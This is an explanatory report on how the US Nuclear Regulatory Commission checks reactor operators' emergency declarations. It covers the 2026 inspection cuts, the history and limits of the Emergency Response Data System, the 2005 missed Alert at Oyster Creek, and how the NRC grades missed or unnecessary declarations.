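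The NRC may also want a conference call between its specialists and the operator. Its managers first consider whether the plant is stable enough, and they tell the operator that the call can wait. The operator chooses which of its employees take part. The NRC accepts these limits because its overriding aim is to avoid distracting people from running the plant safely. An operator under strain can therefore have a good reason to put off the NRC's questions, but NRC staff would find it hard to tell from a distance whether a delay was justified.

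### When the NRC activates its own response

Most events don't lead to a full NRC response. The NRC's undated *Incident Response Plan* distinguishes between normal and activated operation. In normal operation, the headquarters operations officers take reports and the resident inspectors follow them up. Senior NRC leaders decide on a conference call whether an event needs continuous oversight. If it does, they activate the incident response programme, and NRC staff work on the event around the clock until the director of the response, after consulting those leaders, stands them down.

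When the NRC activates its response, it brings in more experts. A reactor safety group independently assesses the plant's condition and what is likely to happen next. A protective measures group does the same for radiation, and a security group assesses any threat or damage to the plant's defences. The NRC can run the response from headquarters or a regional centre and can send a senior representative to work alongside the operator's Emergency Director.

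These groups can check the emergency class much more thoroughly than one duty officer. If they conclude that the core will soon lose cooling, they can compare that forecast with the operator's EALs and ask the operator why it hasn't declared a General Emergency. But they need time to assemble and understand the plant, so they are more useful for judging whether to raise the class later than for checking the first declaration.

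### What the NRC can do if it disagrees

The NRC's first option is to question the operator. A resident inspector can speak to the Shift Manager, the headquarters operations officer can question the caller, and NRC managers can contact their counterparts at the company. NRC staff can point to a reading and the EAL it appears to meet. Both sides use the same approved list of EALs, so they should often be able to settle such a disagreement quickly. A dispute over the "other conditions" threshold would probably take longer because that threshold rests on judgement.

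The NRC can also advise state and local officials, as well as the operator. Under its response plan, NRC staff judge for themselves whether the steps to protect the public are adequate, and officials can ask for their view. Counties that doubt what the operator is telling them can therefore get a second opinion, and they are free to act on it instead of the operator's. But the plan has the NRC advise officials only when they ask, and they have no reason to do so if the plant hasn't told them anything.

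In what the plan calls "rare and unusual circumstances", the NRC can issue an order directing what the operator does on the site. The chair can also invoke emergency powers under a 1980 reorganisation of the agency. The chair then takes over all the commissioners' shared functions relating to that emergency, including issuing orders, and can act without waiting for a vote.

An order is poorly suited to correcting an emergency class. The plan describes orders as a way to direct the on-site response, and it leaves event classification to the operator. It gives NRC staff no procedure for replacing the operator's class with their own. The NRC could perhaps order an operator to declare a General Emergency, but if the operator was refusing to do so during an accident, the NRC would probably need to order more urgent actions too.

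It is unclear whether the NRC has ever overridden an operator's classification. Neither the response plan nor the event procedure cites a case, but this is weak evidence because both are instructions for staff. The NRC's influence could also be missing from the record, because if an operator raises the class after a pointed question from an inspector, the declaration is still the operator's own.

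### The 2026 cuts in inspection

The NRC is now reducing the inspections that support these arrangements. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners approved a revision of the Reactor Oversight Process's baseline inspection programme, the minimum that every operating plant receives. The Senate Appropriations Committee later questioned the change. The NRC staff's proposal, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), put the existing programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two US designs. It recommended cutting this by 38%, to 1,245 hours.

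| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Handling of problems, performance figures and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Emergency preparedness takes the largest proportional cut, 56%. Its inspection procedures for changes to EALs and emergency plans, upkeep of the emergency programme, and drills all move from every year to every two years. The staff argued that inspections had not found problems serious enough to justify a yearly visit. For the cuts as a whole, they cited the industry's improved safety record since 2000.

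Under the new schedule, the NRC requires one inspection in each fixed two-year period. Two inspections can therefore be almost four years apart, if the first is in January at the start of one period and the second is in December at the end of the next. Under the yearly schedule, the longest gap was almost two years. Since operators can make smaller changes to their EALs without prior approval, a bad change could now stay in use longer before an inspector looks at it.

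The 38% figure doesn't quite describe what the commissioners approved, because they changed two parts of the proposal. According to the memorandum recording their decision, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which removes about another 117 hours a year on average. The staff had also wanted to fold a team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems into other work. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team and only every three years. The NRC (2026) still used 38% when it announced the decision.

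The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says the reduction also includes savings made in 2025 and security cuts that were then only proposals. The commissioners have since approved those security cuts, which amount to about half of the hours, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*.

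The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a finding. In emergency preparedness, inspectors would document a shortcoming only if it actually affected the operator's ability to respond to an emergency. The operator would still have to correct lesser problems, but they would not appear in public inspection reports. The NRC's staff paper notes a formal dissent within the staff over this part of the plan.

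#### What happens to the resident inspectors

Every plant operating today has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC staff committed to this only for the current large reactors and left open whether newer designs will need any.

The 38% cut applies to the baseline total, which excludes the 804 hours a year that resident inspectors spend keeping up with the plant's condition. The chance that an inspector is on site when an event begins should therefore stay about the same. The cuts do remove a separate requirement to observe the control room crew every quarter, on the grounds that residents see the crew at work anyway.

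At a typical site, residents will spend 232 fewer hours a year on their own baseline inspections. They will take on work that specialists from the regional offices used to do, including part of the engineering inspection and about 60 hours a year on emergency preparedness, security and other areas. The staff had expected engineering to take 40 to 80 hours of the residents' time each year, but they assumed a yearly inspection, and the commissioners chose one every three years. Residents will also serve as reserves when the NRC needs extra inspectors. The commissioners told the staff to train residents for this work as needed, but a resident who inspects emergency plans only occasionally may still miss things that a specialist would catch.

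The NRC's staff expect the changes to reduce the number of regional inspectors. This could directly affect emergencies, because regional staff back up the resident inspectors and relieve the headquarters operations officer when nobody is at the plant. In their paper, the staff also acknowledge that inspectors may miss some hidden problems and be slower to spot early signs of declining safety.

#### What has taken effect

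The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets a new inspection schedule that took effect on 1 July 2026, with all three emergency-preparedness procedures every two years and the engineering and problem-handling inspections every three years. The manual chapter that assigns at least two resident inspectors to each site took effect the same day. In July 2025, the NRC had already told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items each procedure requires, rather than aim for an average number as before.

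The staff plan to finish reviewing the results by December 2028, and the commissioners said that inspection could increase again if safety performance declines significantly. Further changes may attract less notice because, according to Morgan Lewis, the staff can now revise the oversight process by informing the commissioners, without a vote, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a change is a matter of policy.

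## What the live data link shows the NRC, and when

When no inspector is at the plant, NRC staff at headquarters depend on the crew's telephone reports. The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) sends readings from the plant's computers directly to the NRC, so staff can check those reports against the instruments. But the operator does not have to switch the link on until it has declared an Alert or a higher emergency class.

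### What the link carries

The NRC's current guide to the system, *Emergency Response Data System* (2022), describes four groups of readings. The examples in the table come from the list for pressurised-water reactors.

| Group | Examples | What NRC staff use it to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Core and coolant | Reactor power, coolant pressure, temperature where water leaves the core, flow from the emergency pumps | Whether the core is damaged or soon will be |
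| Containment | Pressure, temperature, hydrogen, water level in the sump | Whether the containment building might fail, and how bad that would be |
| Radioactive release | Radiation in the coolant, in the containment and at the points where gas and liquid leave the plant | How soon the public could be in danger, and how much |
| Weather | Wind speed, wind direction, stability of the air | Where a release would go |

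Appendix E of the federal rules requires at least 30 types of reading from a pressurised-water reactor and 23 from a boiling-water reactor, the other common US design. Many types cover several instruments. Operators can also propose extra readings that would help NRC staff understand their plant.

Once connected, the plant sends a new set of readings every 15 seconds. Each set has a time stamp, and the plant's computer codes each reading as good or doubtful. The data travel over a secure internet connection to the NRC's operations centre, and a backup site takes over if the headquarters computers fail. Staff at the NRC's regional response centres can also see the data. A state within ten miles of the plant can get access if it asks and signs an agreement with the NRC.

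The NRC tests the link with every operating plant each quarter. These tests confirm that the computers can connect, but they don't show whether a busy crew would remember to connect them.

The minimum list leaves out some things that determine the emergency class. It has no reading for the plant's electrical supply, although loss of power can take a plant from an Unusual Event to a General Emergency. If a storm cut off the grid and both diesel generators failed, NRC staff might see pumps stop delivering water, but they would probably learn the reason by telephone. They would also have to learn about a fire or an armed attack by telephone.

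Under the guide, operators should also choose wide-range instruments, even if these are less accurate near normal conditions. For containment pressure, they should choose an instrument that reads up to 100 pounds per square inch over one that stops at 5. Wide-range data are suitable for following a severe accident but less useful for judging whether a reading has just passed a low threshold.

### Who switches it on

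Section 50.72 requires the operator to activate ERDS as soon as possible, and within an hour, after declaring an Alert or higher. The operator doesn't have to activate it for an Unusual Event. The NRC's computers are always ready to receive data, but they can't start the connection.

The rules allow an operator to activate ERDS as late as 75 minutes after the first signs of an Alert. The operator doesn't have to send readings from before the connection, so the crew explains by telephone how the event began. ERDS data alone may therefore not show whether the declaration was late.

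This timing fits the purpose of the link. The NRC defines its main role in an emergency as checking that the operator recommends the right steps to protect the public. An Alert shouldn't require any such steps, so the NRC loses little by not seeing data before one. But the timing also makes ERDS a poor check on the operator's first declaration.

Plants that transmit around the clock are a partial exception. The guide encourages this so that nobody has to start the link by hand during an event. It also says that ERDS is intended only for emergencies, so continuous transmission seems to be for convenience rather than surveillance. The NRC should have these plants' readings from a missed Alert, but someone would still have to look at them.

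### One emergency the link can test and one it can't

At the invented plant from earlier, the Shift Manager declared an Alert at 14:14. Suppose the operator activates ERDS at 14:35. By 15:20 the water leaving the core is much hotter, the water level in the reactor vessel is falling and radiation in the containment has jumped. Together these readings suggest that the fuel cladding and the reactor coolant system have both failed. Pressure in the containment is rising as well, but the operator still has the plant at an Alert.

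NRC specialists can compare these readings with the plant's EALs. Two barriers have apparently failed and the third is under threat, which calls for a General Emergency. The specialists can therefore ask the Emergency Director why the operator hasn't declared one. Without the link, they would have to request each number by telephone, and a crew that had misread an instrument would pass on its mistake. However, ERDS can't correct for a broken sensor, because the NRC and the crew would see the same wrong number.

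Suppose a radiation reading passes the Alert threshold at 02:02 on a Sunday. The crew assumes the monitor is faulty, doesn't compare it with a second one, and declares nothing. The leak stops by itself, and the reading is back to normal by 03:30. ERDS stays off unless the plant transmits continuously. The headquarters operations officer has no reason to call, and the evidence stays in the plant's records until somebody examines it.

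The link would also stay off if the Shift Manager declared an Unusual Event when the plant's condition called for an Alert. The operations officer would get a report by telephone but no readings to check it against.

This is a serious gap because the 13 late or missed declarations described earlier were all Unusual Events or Alerts. The operator activates the link only after declaring an Alert, so it would have been off when the crews made those mistakes.

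### The fuller system that NRC staff proposed

ERDS grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling and part of its core melted. The NRC had trouble getting accurate information from the plant. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Reactor Data* (1980), someone at the plant wrote down a value and later read it over the telephone to someone at the NRC, who wrote it down again and passed it to the analysts. Each step could introduce an error, and the numbers were already old when they arrived.

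NRC staff proposed replacing this with an automatic system, the Nuclear Data Link, and hired Sandia National Laboratories to develop the concept. The proposed system was more ambitious than today's ERDS in most respects, though it would have sent data less often.

| | Nuclear Data Link, as proposed in 1980 | ERDS today |
|---|---|---|
| When plants send data | All the time | After declaring an Alert or higher, unless the operator chooses to send more |
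| Readings | About 100 to 120 | At least 23 to 30 types, many with several instruments |
| Updates | About once a minute | Every 15 seconds |
| Readings from before the event | The previous 30 minutes | None required |
| Who or what starts the record | An automatic alarm or NRC staff | The operator |

The NRC's *Briefing on Upgrade of Operations Center (Nuclear Data Link)* (1980) records the staff explaining the alarm to the commissioners in May 1980. The system would alert the NRC's duty officer if certain readings passed set limits. If no alarm went off, it would discard data more than half an hour old. If the alarm had covered the faulty-looking monitor in the Sunday example, the duty officer would have learned of the reading at about 02:03 and could have looked at data going back to 01:32.

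Even this system would have carried only a small part of the about 2,500 signals that a typical control room could draw on. Bernard Weiss, a staff member, told the commissioners that the chosen readings would not let the NRC understand everything the person in the control room was doing.

The staff put the cost at about $20 million and expected to have the system working in about four years. Another official, Robert Budnitz, recalled that storing 500 readings instead of a dozen would change the cost by only about 10%. Keeping the half hour of earlier data, the most useful feature for checking a declaration, accounted for much more because of the storage and software it needed.

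### Gilinsky's objection and the committee's replies

In a memo of 7 March, Victor Gilinsky (1980), an NRC commissioner, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the agency, whether the NRC should install a live data link and, if so, what kind. Gilinsky accepted that the link could improve the flow of information, but feared that it might "shape NRC's role in an emergency into something other than what is now intended".

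People already disagreed about that role. After Three Mile Island, some wanted the NRC to take over a plant in an emergency, while others thought it had overstepped its authority during the accident and should only monitor and investigate. The NRC told Congress that it could watch the operator, advise it, order particular actions or take over management of the plant. It assumed in its planning that 98% of the time it would only watch and advise. The report also acknowledged the concern that people at headquarters who had more data might start directing the operator.

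The committee replied to Gilinsky on 6 May that the NRC's intended role was not yet well defined, and that it didn't believe a data link would in itself distort that role. It supported some kind of link, but it thought the proposed system would be expensive and might take ten years to put into operation, and it wasn't convinced the NRC needed anything so elaborate. It suggested starting with a simpler version at one or a few plants, so that the NRC could learn from experience and settle its role before specifying the final system.

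The May briefing, nine days later, supported the committee's view that the role was unclear. A staff slide listed the possible roles, with a dotted line under monitoring and advising. The chairman, John Ahearne, thought the commissioners had already agreed that only these two were appropriate. Victor Stello, a senior official presenting the plan, said the agency's role included everything on the slide and the dotted line had little effect on the design. The staff had designed the link for monitoring and advising, but Stello expected the data to also help with decisions about giving orders.

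The September report to Congress proposed a safeguard against what it called "informal direction". NRC advice would go to the operator's managers, not to the people at the controls, and would come from one senior official whose authority the operator knew about. This should prevent several NRC employees from giving the control room conflicting instructions. The safeguard does less to address Gilinsky's deeper worry that having the data would change how the NRC saw its job. The report said that the commissioners had not decided to build any of the systems it described.

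The committee had read this report when it wrote again in November. Its chairman, Milton Plesset (1980), warned in *Nuclear Data Link* that connecting the system to a reactor's instruments might make the reactor less reliable and increase the risk. The committee had seen no detailed analysis ruling this out. NRC staff had raised a similar concern at another plant, arguing that using equipment below safety grade in an information loop created an unacceptable risk. The committee also wanted the NRC to consider whether the link might end up "clouding the lines of responsibility", and to investigate further before committing to a particular system.

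The committee took Gilinsky's worry more seriously in its second letter. In May it had doubted that a data link would distort the NRC's role, but by November it wanted a clearer account of how people would use the link.

### How the NRC arrived at the smaller system

The NRC's staff later decided that an elaborate link that interacted with operators' own systems was inappropriate to the agency's role. According to the NRC's *Task III.A.3*, a history of this part of its response to Three Mile Island, they planned to try a prototype first. They also estimated how much a data link would reduce the chance of a core melting. Most of the inputs were assumptions:

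- 90% of accidents leading to a core melt would develop slowly enough for outside experts to help.
- In 50% of those, the operator's staff would not choose the best response by themselves.
- The operator's own emergency centres would be staffed and available 90% of the time, but would fail to correct the problem in 25% of those cases.
- The NRC's operations centre would then be available 90% of the time and would find the right answer in 50% of cases.

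Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.046, so the NRC's centre, relying on telephone calls, could prevent about 4.5% of core melts. The staff assumed that a data link would make the centre about 50% more successful, preventing roughly another 2%. They compared this with the $8.5 million total cost of a simpler link and gave the project medium priority.

The NRC acknowledged that the estimate was very uncertain. The estimate also counted only the benefit of helping an operator manage an accident better. It gave no value to finding a missed declaration, so it is little help in judging whether continuous monitoring would be worthwhile for that purpose.

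In trials, the NRC received 69 readings from Duke Power's McGuire plant in July 1984 and 60 from Commonwealth Edison's LaSalle plant in August 1985. It later used 65 in an exercise at the Zion plant. According to *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) Implementation*, a 1991 NRC guide by John Jolicoeur, response teams worked more efficiently, assessed events sooner and asked the operator better questions because they no longer had to request individual numbers. The commissioners approved the ERDS concept in 1985. The system would use data systems that operators were already building for their own emergency centres and require no new instruments.

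A 1986 bill in Congress, H.R. 5192, would have gone further by making operators send data whenever the NRC's operations centre asked, as well as after declaring an Alert or higher. The NRC could then have looked into a suspicious event that the operator had not declared. The NRC's *Udall Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Emergency Response Data System* (1986) contains the bill and the testimony on it. Ted McMeekin of Duke Power, which had hosted the first trial, generally supported the idea but objected that the bill didn't limit transmission to emergencies. McMeekin also wanted a provision that NRC staff had no authority to intervene in running the plant, and the bill's sponsor drafted an amendment to add one.

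The NRC did not get the power to request data in this way. In August 1989, its *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) still asked operators to volunteer. The letter put the usual cost to the operator at $20,000 to $50,000 per reactor and stated that ERDS would not change the NRC's role. The NRC said it would like, but did not require, readings from before activation where an operator's system could supply them.

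By June 1991 the NRC had proposed a rule to make ERDS compulsory. A survey of 92 reactors found that the average boiling-water reactor could send 79% of the readings the NRC wanted, and the average pressurised-water reactor 93%. The crew would supply the rest by telephone. Plants connected to the original version in 1991 and 1992, and every operating plant must now have ERDS.

### Should the NRC watch plants all the time?

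Continuous monitoring could fill the gap in the Sunday example. An automatic alarm might reveal a missed Alert while it was happening, including at night, when inspectors are rarely at the plant. The NRC would also have a record, independent of the operator's files, of the minutes before a declaration. And staff could start assessing a fast-moving accident without waiting for anyone to activate the link.

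Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 1980, because plants already have the connection and the NRC encourages them to leave it on. The larger expense would probably be staff to handle the alarms. If each of the 94 reactors listed in the current guide produced one false alarm a month, the headquarters operations officer would have to investigate about three a day, and each might require a call to a control room. Making the alarms less sensitive would reduce this work but miss more real events.

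The guide also partly addresses the reliability concern by requiring isolation devices wherever ERDS might connect to a safety system, to protect the source of the data. The plant's computers would still be a common weak point. The NRC recognised in 1980 that if the control room's safety display, the operator's emergency centres and the NRC all used the same data system, one failure could leave all of them without data.

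Responsibility is a harder problem. At present, an operator that misses an Alert cannot say that the NRC was watching and raised no objection. With continuous monitoring it could, and a Shift Manager with a doubtful reading might wait to see whether headquarters called. The NRC would also find it harder to just observe. Its 1980 report pointed out that declining to decide can matter as much as acting, and this would apply to an official who saw an alarm and did nothing.

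More data could also give the NRC false confidence. Duke Power argued in 1986 that only people at the plant had a full picture, because they knew which equipment was damaged or out of service. An NRC analyst looking at normal readings might conclude that nothing was wrong during a fire or an electrical fault that the list doesn't cover.

The NRC raised a related problem after the Fukushima accident, when it considered networks of fixed radiation monitors around plants. Its *Evaluation of Real-Time Radiation Monitoring* examined a ring of 16 monitors one mile from a reactor. The monitors would be about 628 metres apart, but on a calm night the cloud of radioactive material might be only 236 metres wide. If every wind direction were equally likely, the cloud would pass between two monitors about 62% of the time, and both would show less than a tenth of the peak dose rate. Staff also feared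 that putting the data online would lead people to evacuate unnecessarily. ERDS differs from these monitors because it takes many of its readings inside the plant, but they show how a continuous feed can give false reassurance.

As a compromise, every plant could transmit continuously and the NRC could store the data without watching it live. Inspectors could then check what the instruments had shown before a declaration, or during an event that nobody declared. This would avoid most false alarms and give headquarters less opportunity to interfere. It would also make a missed Alert harder to hide, though it wouldn't warn the counties any sooner.

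### The link in 2026

The NRC modernised the ERDS equipment in 2007 but left the operator in charge of activating it. After Fukushima, the agency placed the question of ERDS's capability in the third of three tiers of follow-up work. That tier was for recommendations that needed more study or depended on other work.

In July, the NRC (2026) announced a proposed rule on performance-based emergency planning that would also let operators use planning zones suited to their plant's design. The announcement doesn't mention ERDS, but the proposal runs to more than 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, so it could still affect the link in ways the announcement doesn't cover.

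Access to plant data also came up in the review that led to this year's inspection cuts. NRC staff first planned to create a better set of performance figures for operators to report, and then reduce inspections in the areas those figures covered. Industry representatives responded that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use to decide what to inspect. The staff concluded that a wholesale revision of the figures would not bring the expected benefits, so they dropped it and turned to the inspections.

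The industry was talking about data for planning inspections, not about ERDS. Inspectors at a plant can read its logs and see its instruments, and in 1986 Duke Power said that NRC staff on its sites could use the same live data as its own employees. But this access helps only when an inspector is on site and looking, and it doesn't give headquarters a live view of a plant that hasn't declared an emergency.

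## How the NRC judges a declaration afterwards

If no inspector was at the plant and the data link was off, the NRC has to judge the operator's decision from logs, recorded readings and people's memories. Inspectors use these to work out whether the plant met an EAL, when staff could have known, and what the operator should have declared. If the operator got it wrong, the NRC grades the failure from Green to Red.

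### The missed Alert at Oyster Creek

AmerGen Energy ran the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which drew its cooling water from a canal through screens. Early on 6 August 2005, sea grass clogged the screens on the north side. The reactor was at about 40% power, according to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the water level at the intake fell for about an hour.

An instrument showed this level as a pressure. Under the plant's EALs, a reading below 0.94 pounds per square inch called for an Unusual Event, and one below 0.50 called for an Alert. The reading fell to zero. According to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2006), between 2:35 and 3:40 a.m. the crew did not use the EAL list properly and declared neither an Unusual Event nor an Alert.

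Because nobody declared an Alert, AmerGen didn't call in its emergency organisation to help the crew. If the event had got worse, state and local officials might also have started their response late. On a weekend night, neither a resident inspector nor ERDS was likely to catch the mistake.

The NRC's review took five months.

| Date | Step | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2005 | The NRC's follow-up inspection begins | 19 |
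| 23 September | Inspectors discuss their results with the plant's managers | 48 |
| 4 November | The NRC proposes a White finding | 90 |
| 10 November | AmerGen tells the NRC that it can't contest the finding | 96 |
| 9 December | AmerGen explains the causes and its corrections in writing | 125 |
| 9 January 2006 | The NRC makes the White finding final | 156 |

The NRC identified the finding during this inspection. Its letter does not make clear who first realised that the water level had passed the thresholds, and AmerGen's staff may have noticed before the inspectors arrived. The case is therefore good evidence that inspectors can establish weeks later that an operator missed a declaration, but weaker evidence that they would discover this without the operator's help.

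A White finding means low to moderate safety significance. This finding was the plant's second White in emergency preparedness within a year. The NRC said it issued the first because the plant had been slow to correct a wrong value in an EAL used to declare a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency. According to an NRC press release, the two findings moved the plant into a category that brings closer scrutiny.

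### Who investigates

The resident inspectors usually start the review. NRC inspectors confirm the emergency class and the notifications, read logs, computer data and recorder traces, and interview the staff involved when appropriate. They can also check working hours for signs of fatigue. The NRC budgets about 55 hours a year for all such follow-up at a two-reactor site, so inspectors can't reconstruct every event in depth.

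Inspectors also review every written event report, normally within a year of receiving it. If the operator later cancels a report, inspectors still review it, together with the cancellation letter. They may also examine why an operator retracted a telephone report.

For a more serious event, the NRC can send a team. From smallest to largest, the possible responses are a special inspection, an augmented inspection team, and an incident investigation team. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Reactors* (2011) described two ways to choose among them.

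One way is to estimate how likely the event was to lead to core damage, given the equipment that was working at the time. The NRC's event procedure says analysts may have a first estimate within four to eight hours of getting the information they need. Under the 2011 criteria, a probability below one in a million called for no extra inspection, and an augmented inspection team became an option above one in 100,000.

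This test could easily miss a failure to declare an emergency, because failing to call the county doesn't make the plant's equipment less reliable. The NRC therefore also had criteria that needed no risk estimate. A significant failure to carry out the emergency plan in a real event, including a failure to classify the event or notify the authorities, was enough for the NRC to consider a special inspection. An event that led to a Site Area Emergency was enough for it to consider an incident investigation team, even if the operator had handled the event perfectly.

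Meeting a criterion didn't oblige the NRC to send anyone, but staff were expected to record why they hadn't. The NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023) introduced a seven-day limit for completing these evaluations. After an audit by the agency's inspector general, it also provided for publishing decisions that contain no sensitive information. The NRC kept the option of deciding on fixed criteria alone. The current version of the chapter dates from May 2025, according to the NRC (2026) list of manual chapters.

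### Working out what staff could have known

In the earlier Sunday example, the crew dismissed a high radiation reading at 02:02 as a monitor fault and did not declare an emergency. Suppose that on Monday a resident inspector finds a short note about a faulty monitor in the control-room log.

The inspector can first get the recorder trace, which shows that the high reading was available from 02:02, and then check whether the reading was genuine. If a second monitor's reading rose at the same time, the crew could have confirmed the high reading by comparing the two, and should have declared an Alert by 02:17. If the second monitor showed nothing unusual and a technician later finds a fault in the first, there was probably no emergency to declare.

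Interviews can add what the instruments don't record, such as who saw the reading, why they dismissed it, and whether the crew was busy with something more urgent. The inspector then compares the evidence with the EAL list in force at the time and judges the crew by what it knew or should have known.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the operator. Federal rules require operators to give the NRC complete and accurate information, and a recorder trace is harder to slant than a log entry. The weakness is that someone needs a reason to look at the trace. If the crew had written nothing about the monitor, the inspector might never have asked for its trace.

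### How the NRC grades a missed declaration

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its grading guidance for emergency preparedness, Appendix B of Manual Chapter 0609, in May 2026. Inspectors first ask whether a mistake stopped an important part of the emergency plan from working. If the emergency staff noticed the mistake themselves and corrected it in time, it may not count as a failure. For example, engineers might misdiagnose an accident, and a colleague checking their work might correct the diagnosis in time.

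If the failure does count, one of the two main factors in its grade is the emergency class that the operator declared or should have declared. If the operator chose the wrong class, inspectors use the correct one, so that calling a Site Area Emergency an Unusual Event doesn't lead to a milder grade.

The other factor is which part of the plan failed. The NRC treats some parts as especially important to public safety, including classifying the event, notifying state and local authorities, assessing radiation doses and recommending protective measures. A missed declaration is always a failure in one of these parts.

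The table compares missed declarations with EALs so faulty that they would have prevented the right declaration. The middle column applies when no other EAL would have made up for the fault.

| Emergency class | Faulty EAL found before an emergency | Missed declaration in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Green | Probably Green |
| Alert | Green | White at Oyster Creek |
| Site Area Emergency | White | Probably Yellow |
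| General Emergency | Yellow | Probably Red |

The "probably" entries are inferences. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that failures in real emergencies generally get higher grades, because a fault found in a routine inspection could only have harmed the public later. At Oyster Creek, the NRC graded the missed Alert one colour above a faulty Alert threshold. The table applies the same difference to the two highest classes by assumption, and it ranks a missed Unusual Event below a missed Alert.

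The grade doesn't depend on how likely the accident was, because the NRC reasons that by the time an operator needs the emergency plan, the emergency has already happened. In other areas, the NRC may estimate how much a fault raised the risk of core damage. A missed declaration can also get a high severity grade without causing harm. Oyster Creek received a White finding for a delay that might have affected its neighbours if the event had got worse.

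Inspectors must consider mitigating factors before assigning a colour, and they must consult specialists at headquarters about anything above Green. The operator can also respond. The NRC offered AmerGen the chance to reply at a formal conference or in writing before it decided, and gave it 30 days to appeal afterwards.

A missed declaration often leads to other failures. For instance, if a crew declares an Unusual Event instead of an Alert, extra staff may arrive late. The inspection report describes both problems, but the NRC grades only the wrong declaration unless the second problem had a separate cause. If poor training or a bad procedure caused the wrong declaration, inspectors grade that weakness too and use whichever grade is higher.

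### When the NRC excuses a delay

Because the 15-minute limit is flexible, a late declaration doesn't always lead to a finding. In the original example, the crew had until 14:17 to declare an Alert. Suppose it declared one at 14:21 because the Shift Manager was directing urgent work to stop a radioactive leak. If the four-minute delay made no difference to the counties, the NRC would generally not issue a finding.

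The answer changes if the Shift Manager was late because the operator had put too few people on the shift. The operator could have foreseen and prevented that, so inspectors would also examine whether its staffing met the requirements. The NRC makes the same distinction for late notifications. The operator may not be at fault if it can't reach a county, but it is responsible for keeping its telephone list up to date.

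### How the NRC grades an unnecessary declaration

Over-classification has its own scale, based on what public officials did in response.

| What officials did | Grade |
|---|---|
| Took no measures to protect the public | Green at least |
| Ordered measures other than evacuation, such as sheltering or closing schools early | Possibly White |
| Evacuated the public | Possibly Yellow |

The scale reflects the harm that an unnecessary evacuation can do, but the operator isn't held fully responsible when officials overreact. For example, if officials evacuated the whole area around a plant in response to an Alert, the NRC's guidance suggests considering a Green finding, because the evacuation was clearly out of proportion.

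The NRC also looks for weaknesses that could cause over-classification later. If a faulty procedure would lead to an unnecessary declaration, the finding is Green, but it may be White if local plans would then automatically require an action such as a school evacuation.

### Do the grades favour caution or silence?

For the serious classes, the NRC grades declaring too high more leniently than declaring too low. If a crew can't tell whether the plant is at an Alert or a Site Area Emergency and wrongly declares the higher class, the finding is probably Green, or White if schools close. If it wrongly declares the lower class, the finding is probably Yellow. In its guidance, the NRC also encourages conservative decisions when events are uncertain.

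The NRC's treatment of false alarms and missed emergencies differs less for a General Emergency, the highest class. Declaring one by mistake could lead to an evacuation and a Yellow finding, while failing to declare a real one would probably lead to a Red finding. A crew still does better by declaring, but a false alarm has worse consequences for it than at the lower classes.

The NRC probably assigns the same colour to failing to declare an Unusual Event as to declaring one unnecessarily. But a missed declaration is harder to detect, because an inspector has to find it, whereas the operator announces an unnecessary one to the state, the counties and the NRC.

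As a rough calculation, suppose a crew thinks there is a 50% chance that the plant has met an EAL, and that every mistake the NRC learns of leads to a finding. If the crew declares, it has a 50% chance of being wrong and getting a Green finding. If it stays silent, it has the same chance of being wrong but gets a finding only if the NRC discovers the mistake. For an Unusual Event, staying silent is therefore less likely to lead to a finding, unless the NRC discovers every missed declaration.

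Failing to declare an Alert would be a White finding. If the operator considers a White finding five times as bad as a Green one, declaring is the better choice when the NRC finds more than 20% of missed Alerts. The choice also depends on the crew's confidence. If the crew is 80% sure the plant has met the threshold for an Unusual Event, declaring is the better choice when the NRC finds more than 25% of missed Unusual Events.

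This calculation probably overstates the case for silence. The NRC records a finding only for problems that the operator could have foreseen and prevented, so a reasonable declaration that proves unnecessary might not lead to one. A Shift Manager is also unlikely to work out inspection grades during an emergency. The grades are more likely to matter earlier, when managers write procedures and train crews on how to treat doubtful readings.

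All 13 of the late or missed declarations from 2000 to 2009 were for Unusual Events or Alerts, the two least serious classes of emergency, for which the NRC grades a failure to declare most leniently. The lenient grading may have contributed, but less serious emergencies are also more common, which could explain the pattern on its own.

### Failing to tell the NRC

The NRC can give a plant's failure to notify the counties a high severity grade, because notifying them is one of the functions that directly protect the public. But breaking the rule on reporting to the NRC gets no more than Green in the emergency-preparedness grading.

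The NRC deals with reporting failures mainly through what it calls traditional enforcement, which it uses alongside the colours. The NRC explains in its technical basis that, under its enforcement policy, a failure to report a condition is as significant as the condition itself, so failing to report a minor event is a minor violation.

An operator that hides a serious event can be penalised according to the event's significance, not only for a missing telephone call. This removes one possible reason to hide the event, but it is a weak deterrent if the NRC is unlikely to discover it. The enforcement policy therefore also lets the NRC treat wilful violations, including minor ones, more severely. To use this against an operator that declared nothing, the NRC would have to show that the crew knew about the emergency.

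### Fewer minor failures in public reports

An inspector records a problem as a finding and gives it a colour only if it is "more than minor". The NRC raised this threshold in 2026. To meet it in emergency preparedness, a problem must now have affected one of the functions most important to public safety.

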